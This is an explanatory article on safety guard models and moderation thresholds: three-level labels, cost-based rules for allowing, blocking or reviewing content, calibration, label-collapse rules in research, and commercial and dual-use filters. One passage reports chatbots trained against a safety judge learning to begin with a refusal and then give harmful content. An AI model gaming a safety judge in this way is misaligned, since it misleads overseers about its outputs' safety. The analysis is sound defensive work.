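Wang and colleagues' 8B guard model predicted the exact level for 71.5% of test items and came within one level for 96.6%. Always choosing the middle level would come within one level 60% of the time. The test labels came from other models, though. On 600 items, the model matched the most common answer of five human annotators 59.8% of the time and came within one level of it 91.7% of the time. The labels it had learned from matched that answer less often, 52.5% of the time. Training on many examples may have averaged out some of the labeling models'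 individual errors.

The model also gives a continuous score from 0 to 100, but small differences in it mean very little. When two items were less than five points apart, annotators considered the higher-scoring one riskier only 34% of the time and often saw no difference. That figure rose to 97% when the gap was at least 50 points. A threshold of 60 will therefore separate many items near the boundary more or less arbitrarily.

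Wang and colleagues used thresholds from 20 to 65 for binary benchmarks. On seven of the 11 benchmarks, the threshold was 20, which counts nearly all disputed content as unsafe and is in effect strict mode. The threshold for OpenAI's moderation set was 65, which is closer to loose mode.

In this study, a version trained on two labels had an average F1 of about 68 on the 11 tests, and a version trained on five levels had about 78. Adding the continuous score raised this to about 81. These results look like the strongest evidence that more levels improve binary detection, but the ten-point gain may come from the extra training examples rather than the extra levels. The researchers trained the two-label version only on the "safe core" and "unsafe core" items, so it never saw a disputed example. A fairer comparison would have kept all the items and collapsed the three middle levels into safe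 and unsafe.

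## How a middle label becomes a decision to allow, block or review

A guard model's label or score has no effect until a platform attaches an action to it. If the only actions are "allow" and "block", a continuous score gives the platform many operating points, while three labels give it two, because it can either block "Controversial" items (strict mode) or allow them (loose mode). A platform could operate between the two modes by blocking a random share of the "Controversial" items. In the test by Ovalle and colleagues, blocking a random 18% of the "Controversial" requests along with the "Unsafe" ones would keep Qwen3Guard's false alarms to 10% of safe requests and catch about 57% of harmful ones. But a threshold on the model's probabilities caught 62% within the same limit, and it would be easier to justify to users than random blocking.

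To keep the middle category in use, the platform needs a third action. It can send the item to a human reviewer, show it with a warning, or give a limited answer.

### When review is the cheapest option

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a classifier should decline to decide. A version for moderation needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the item is harmful.
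- m is the cost of missing harm.
- b is the cost of wrongly blocking something harmless.
- r is the cost of a review.

If correct decisions cost nothing and reviewers are always right, the expected costs are:

allow: p × m

block: (1 − p) × b

review: r

Review is cheaper than allowing when r < p × m, or p > r/m. It is cheaper than blocking when r < (1 − p) × b, or p < 1 − r/b. Review is therefore the cheapest option when

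r/m < p < 1 − r/b

With m = 10, b = 4 and r = 1, that is between 0.10 and 0.75.

| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Allow |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1 | Review |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1 | Review |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 1 | Block |

Without reviewers, the platform should block when p × m exceeds (1 − p) × b, which happens when p is above b/(m + b), or 0.29 in this example.

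Chow gave every error the same penalty. If that penalty is 1 and the penalty for declining to decide is c, the classifier should decline whenever p lies between c and 1 − c, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends the rule to unequal penalties. The range is then no longer centred on 0.5. In the example, it starts close to 0 because the penalty for missing harm is so high.

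The range in which review has the lowest expected loss disappears once r reaches mb/(m + b), which is 2.86 here. Reviewer mistakes also shrink it. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, it runs only from about 0.15 to 0.57. When people disagree about an item because of their values, reviewers can't be right or wrong until the platform has decided whose view its policy follows.

The rule also assumes that there are enough reviewers. If they can handle only 5% of items, the platform can raise r in the formula until only 5% fall in the range, so that reviewers get the items where review saves the most.

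A chatbot user won't wait an hour for a reviewer. Ovalle and colleagues designed their guard model for logged conversations, so the user has already read a harmful answer by the time anyone reviews it. Review can then lead to a suspended account or a better filter, but it doesn't prevent the first harm, so r in the formula would have to include that harm.

### Why the probabilities need to be calibrated

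The cut-offs come from costs alone, so the rule works only if about 20% of items scored 0.20 are harmful, and likewise for other scores. Suppose an overconfident model gives an item 0.05 when the true probability is 0.20. The platform allows the item at an expected cost of 2, although review would have cost 1. If the model gives 0.95 when the true probability is 0.60, the platform blocks the item at an expected cost of 1.6, and review would again have cost 1. Overconfidence moves items out of the review range at both ends, which makes the review queue misleadingly short.

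*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice. However, a platform needs to know only whether p is above or below each cut-off, so mistaking 0.88 for 0.96 does not change the decision here. Alternatively, the platform can label a sample of its own traffic, try pairs of cut-offs on the model's scores, and keep the pair with the lowest total loss. This works if the model ranks items well, even if it is not calibrated.

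Models that reason before giving a verdict tend to produce scores close to 0 or 1, as in Na's study, which leaves few useful cut-offs. In Ovalle and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general language model, had almost the same F1 on requests as Iris Content Guard (88.5 against 88.8). By default it flagged 8.6% of safe requests and, judging by its F1, caught about 87% of harmful ones. When the researchers raised its threshold to flag at most 5% of safe requests, it caught only 46.6% of harmful ones, compared with 78.6% for Iris. A team with limited time for review would therefore get very different results from these two models, despite their nearly equal F1 scores.

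### How likely is a "Controversial" item to be harmful?

The three labels don't come with probabilities, so software that uses numeric scores has to assign one to each label. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail gives developers a common interface to many guard models. According to its page on *Qwen3Guard*, any-guardrail scores "Safe" as 0, "Controversial" as 0.5 and "Unsafe" as 1. It also returns a pass or fail. Strict mode is on by default, so "Controversial" content fails unless the developer turns strict mode off. Text also fails if the software can't find a label in the model's output.

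The page on *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, the version that checks a response token by token, describes the same scores, but they are based on the worst label found anywhere in the prompt or response. So by default, one "Controversial" token is enough to fail a long answer.

The 0.5 is a convention, not a measured probability. It also adds no operating points, because any threshold between 0 and 0.5 is equivalent to strict mode and any threshold between 0.5 and 1 is equivalent to loose mode. A developer who put 0.5 into the cost rule above would send every "Controversial" item to review, or block it if there were no reviewers.

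The F1 scores and false alarms reported by Ovalle and colleagues imply that Qwen3Guard labelled about 534 harmful and 402 safe requests "Controversial", so about 57% of the requests with that label were harmful. But 46% of all requests in that test were harmful, far more than most platforms would see. The last column therefore assumes that only 5% of requests are harmful and keeps the model's error rates the same.

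| Qwen3Guard's label | Harmful in the test | Harmful if 5% of all requests are |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 14% | 1% |
| Controversial | 57% | 7.5% |
| Unsafe | 88% | 31% |

With the costs in the example, the platform in the last column should allow "Controversial" requests and review "Unsafe" ones. If its requests had the test's mix, it should review "Controversial" requests and block "Unsafe" ones. It should also review "Safe" requests in that case, since 14% is above the lower cut-off of 10%. Any fixed number for the middle label would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two mixes.

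The last column's figures for the two upper labels are probably too low, because false alarms are rarer in ordinary traffic than in this test. The test also defines "harmful" by Ovalle and colleagues' policy, not Qwen's. A platform could get its own figures by having people check a few hundred items that received each label.

### How researchers count the third label

Researchers use Qwen3Guard to measure how often chatbots give unsafe answers, and as a rival for new guard models. In both cases they need a rule for "Controversial", and they have chosen different ones:

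- *PGuard* (2026), which presents a new guard model, runs Qwen3Guard in strict mode for comparison.
- *N-GLARE* (2025) counts only "Unsafe" in its unsafe rate, as in loose mode.
- *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), on training chatbots with a safety judge called Jev, counts both "Safe" and "Controversial" answers as safe in its safety score.
- *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) adds half the probability of "Controversial" to the probability of "Unsafe".

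*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on Qwen3Guard and counts an attack as successful if the guard model classifies a harmful prompt as safe. This definition allows only two outputs, safe and unsafe, so it doesn't specify how to count Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label.

Suppose Qwen3Guard labels 1,000 of a chatbot's answers and finds 850 safe, 100 controversial and 50 unsafe. The unsafe rate is 5% in loose mode and 15% in strict mode. Counting each controversial answer as half unsafe gives 10%. A reader who saw 5% in one paper and 15% in another might conclude that one chatbot was three times as dangerous as the other, although their answers could be identical.

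Half weights also hide why a prompt scored in the middle. The misuse benchmark converts the combined probability to a scale from 1 to 10, where a prompt gets 5.5 if Qwen3Guard assigns all the probability to "Controversial". A prompt with equal probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" gets the same score, even though it may need a better classifier rather than a policy decision.

The collapse rule can also change which guard model scores highest. Wang and colleagues compared their 8B model, SafeAtlas Guard, with both modes of Qwen3Guard on four text benchmarks. The table gives the F1 scores.

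| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | SafeAtlas Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench prompts | 99.5 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| OpenAI moderation | 68.2 | 80.8 | 76.6 |
| HarmBench responses | 86.7 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| SafeRLHF | 69.9 | 64.3 | 72.4 |
| Average | 81.1 | 82.5 | 83.7 |

On OpenAI's benchmark, SafeAtlas Guard scores eight points higher than Qwen3Guard's strict mode and four points lower than its loose mode. Its average across benchmarks is higher than either mode's. But if Qwen3Guard used its better mode on each benchmark, as in the averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, it would average 84.2, slightly more than SafeAtlas Guard. Neither comparison is clearly fairer. Wang and colleagues also set different thresholds for their own model on different benchmarks, but they chose them on separate validation data, whereas picking the better mode requires the test results.

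Ovalle and colleagues also tested both modes, and their charts show the average of the two. The average F1 on requests is 71.2, but a user of either mode would get a different score. Their tables are more useful because they list the modes separately.

Loose mode can hide a problem during training. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, chatbots learned to produce answers that a safety judge scored highly. With one of the judges, some answers began with a refusal but then supplied the harmful content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers "Unsafe", and the paper's safety score counts the other 292 as safe, including any labelled "Controversial".

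The paper also has a little evidence on whether "Controversial" answers are less harmful than "Unsafe" ones. People checked answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labelled "Unsafe" or "Controversial", and judged 13.3% of them harmful. Among the "Unsafe" answers alone, they judged two of 18 (11.1%) harmful. Eighteen answers are too few to show that the labels are equivalent, but the results give no support for treating "Controversial" as safe in such cases.

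The judge model's instructions, like the collapse rule, can change a reported rate. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested a single judge model with 12 versions of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure moved the share by as much as 20 percentage points. Papers that use a guard model as a judge should therefore state the exact prompt as well as the collapse rule, and preferably publish the counts for all three labels so that readers can apply a different rule.

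### Cut-offs in Microsoft's and Google's filters

Commercial filters have more levels than Qwen3Guard, but most settings still end in "allow" or "block". The *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Microsoft's older moderation service used a binary classification for each type of content, while the newer service uses several severity levels.

Microsoft's version for AI models has four levels (safe, low, medium and high) for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Low covers prejudiced views and mild depictions in fiction, medium covers bullying and graphic depictions, and high covers extremist content and endorsement of serious harm. Google's Gemini API has similar options, but Google bases them on the probability that content is unsafe.

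| Cut-off | Microsoft flags | Gemini API blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high severity | Low, medium and high probability |
| Medium | Medium and high severity | Medium and high probability |
| High | High severity only | High probability only |
| Off | Nothing | Nothing in the adjustable categories |

Microsoft's "Low" setting flags the most content, but its documentation wrongly calls "Low" the least restrictive setting and "High" the most restrictive. A developer who trusted the description could end up with the opposite of the intended filter.

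Microsoft sets the text filter to medium by default for models that customers rent from its catalogue, so low-severity content gets through. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, saying the models are already safe enough for most uses. It always blocks some content, such as material that endangers children.

A strict cut-off can block messages from people who need help. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who is struggling after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. At the "Low" setting, the filter would flag this message along with material that encourages eating disorders. No cut-off can separate the two because they have the same severity level, even though the message calls for a supportive answer and the eating disorder material calls for a refusal.

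By default, Google's cloud service blocks an item if either the probability or the severity of harm reaches the chosen level. In an example from the documentation, a reply has a negligible probability of being hate speech but a low severity score. With the strictest cut-off, the default method would block this reply, but the service's probability-only method would not.

Under the cost rule, severity would instead change m. If a miss would be 100 times as bad, the platform should block at a much lower probability, but it could still allow an item that is almost certainly harmless. Google's "either" rule doesn't weigh severity against probability. As a rough substitute, both companies let platforms set a separate cut-off for each category of harm.

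Neither company's block settings include a human reviewer, but a developer can add one. Google has a setting that returns the scores without blocking anything, though not all customers can use it. With that setting, a developer could choose a range of scores to send to a reviewer, after checking that, for example, about 30% of items with a score of 0.3 are harmful.

### Dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity

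AI companies call a request dual use when the answer could help both attackers and defenders, or both vaccine researchers and someone planning an attack. OpenAI argues in its GPT-5 system card that a binary choice between answering and refusing is especially poorly suited to these requests, because a general answer may be safe when a detailed one isn't. It therefore trained GPT-5 to give safe completions, which are as helpful as the safety policy permits. This allows the model to give a limited answer, as a third option besides answering fully and refusing, without involving a reviewer.

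Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes for the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026.

| Class | Description | Treatment for general users |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps attackers far more than defenders | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Normal work for security professionals, but with a high potential for harm | Blocked until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
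| Low-risk dual use | Mostly helps defenders | Often allowed, but a large fraction is blocked |
| Benign | Little or no chance of abuse | Allowed, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic writes that context separates legitimate requests in the high-risk class from harmful ones, in particular who is asking and with what authorisation. Neither of the two middle classes records doubt about what a request means, but a classifier that reads only the conversation usually can't verify who is asking or what authorisation they have.

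Blocking part of the low-risk class is deliberate. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and only requests that look very clearly safe avoid it. In the cost rule, this means m is very large. If missing harm has a weight of 1,000 and wrongful blocking has a weight of 4, the platform should block anything with more than a 0.4% chance of being harmful, and nearly everything it blocks near that cut-off will be harmless.

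The same request can also move to a different class over time. Anthropic puts finding a software vulnerability in the high-risk class if other widely available models can't easily find it, and in the low-risk class if they can. As other models improve, more of this work should become low risk. The system card for Fable 5.1, a later version, reports that Anthropic designed its safeguards to block the same risky dual-use exchanges but allow some vulnerability discovery.

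A system can block a request and still have a less capable model answer it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes blocked biology requests to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Wrongful blocking then does less harm because the user still gets an answer. If this reduces b from 4 to 1 in the earlier example and the weaker model adds no danger, the cut-off for blocking falls from 0.29 to 0.09, so it is reasonable to block more. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

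When Fable 5 came out, its classifiers blocked almost all biology requests. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules, and in its tests the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results now usually reach Fable 5, while professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology still doesn't. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement doesn't include a figure for how many it misses. Without one, we can't tell how much of the drop came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive cut-off.

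Both companies also give selected users more access. Anthropic released the model behind Fable 5 in two configurations. Its system card describes Fable 5 as the one with extra safeguards for general use, while the other, Mythos 5, is for limited access. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic now offers the newest version to vetted organisations through its verification programmes, and security teams can apply for advanced cybersecurity abilities on several other models. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI provides a less restricted service to selected institutions after considering factors such as their biosafety and security controls.

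According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can also refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

In the cost rule, knowing who is asking changes p. Suppose 1% of all people who send a certain request mean harm, but only 0.01% of verified researchers who send it do. With the cut-off of 0.4%, the platform should block the request from the public and allow it from the researchers. A label on the text alone could not separate the two groups, because both send the same text. Poor vetting or stolen accounts could make the true figure for "verified" users much higher than 0.01%.

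### Showing borderline posts to fewer people

A social media platform can also leave a borderline post up but recommend it to fewer people. This is never the best choice under the simplest assumptions, where harm is proportional to the number of people who see the post and wrongful restriction is proportional to the number kept from seeing it. For a post with a 40% chance of being harmful and the same losses as before, the expected loss is 4 for allowing it, 2.4 for blocking it, and 3.2 for halving its audience.

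Reduced distribution makes sense if the harm comes mainly from recommendations to strangers and the author mostly cares about reaching existing followers. If it prevents 80% of the harm and hurts a wrongly restricted author only 20% as much as removal would, the expected loss falls to about 1.3. That is lower than the expected loss from allowing or blocking the post, and not much higher than that from having someone review it.
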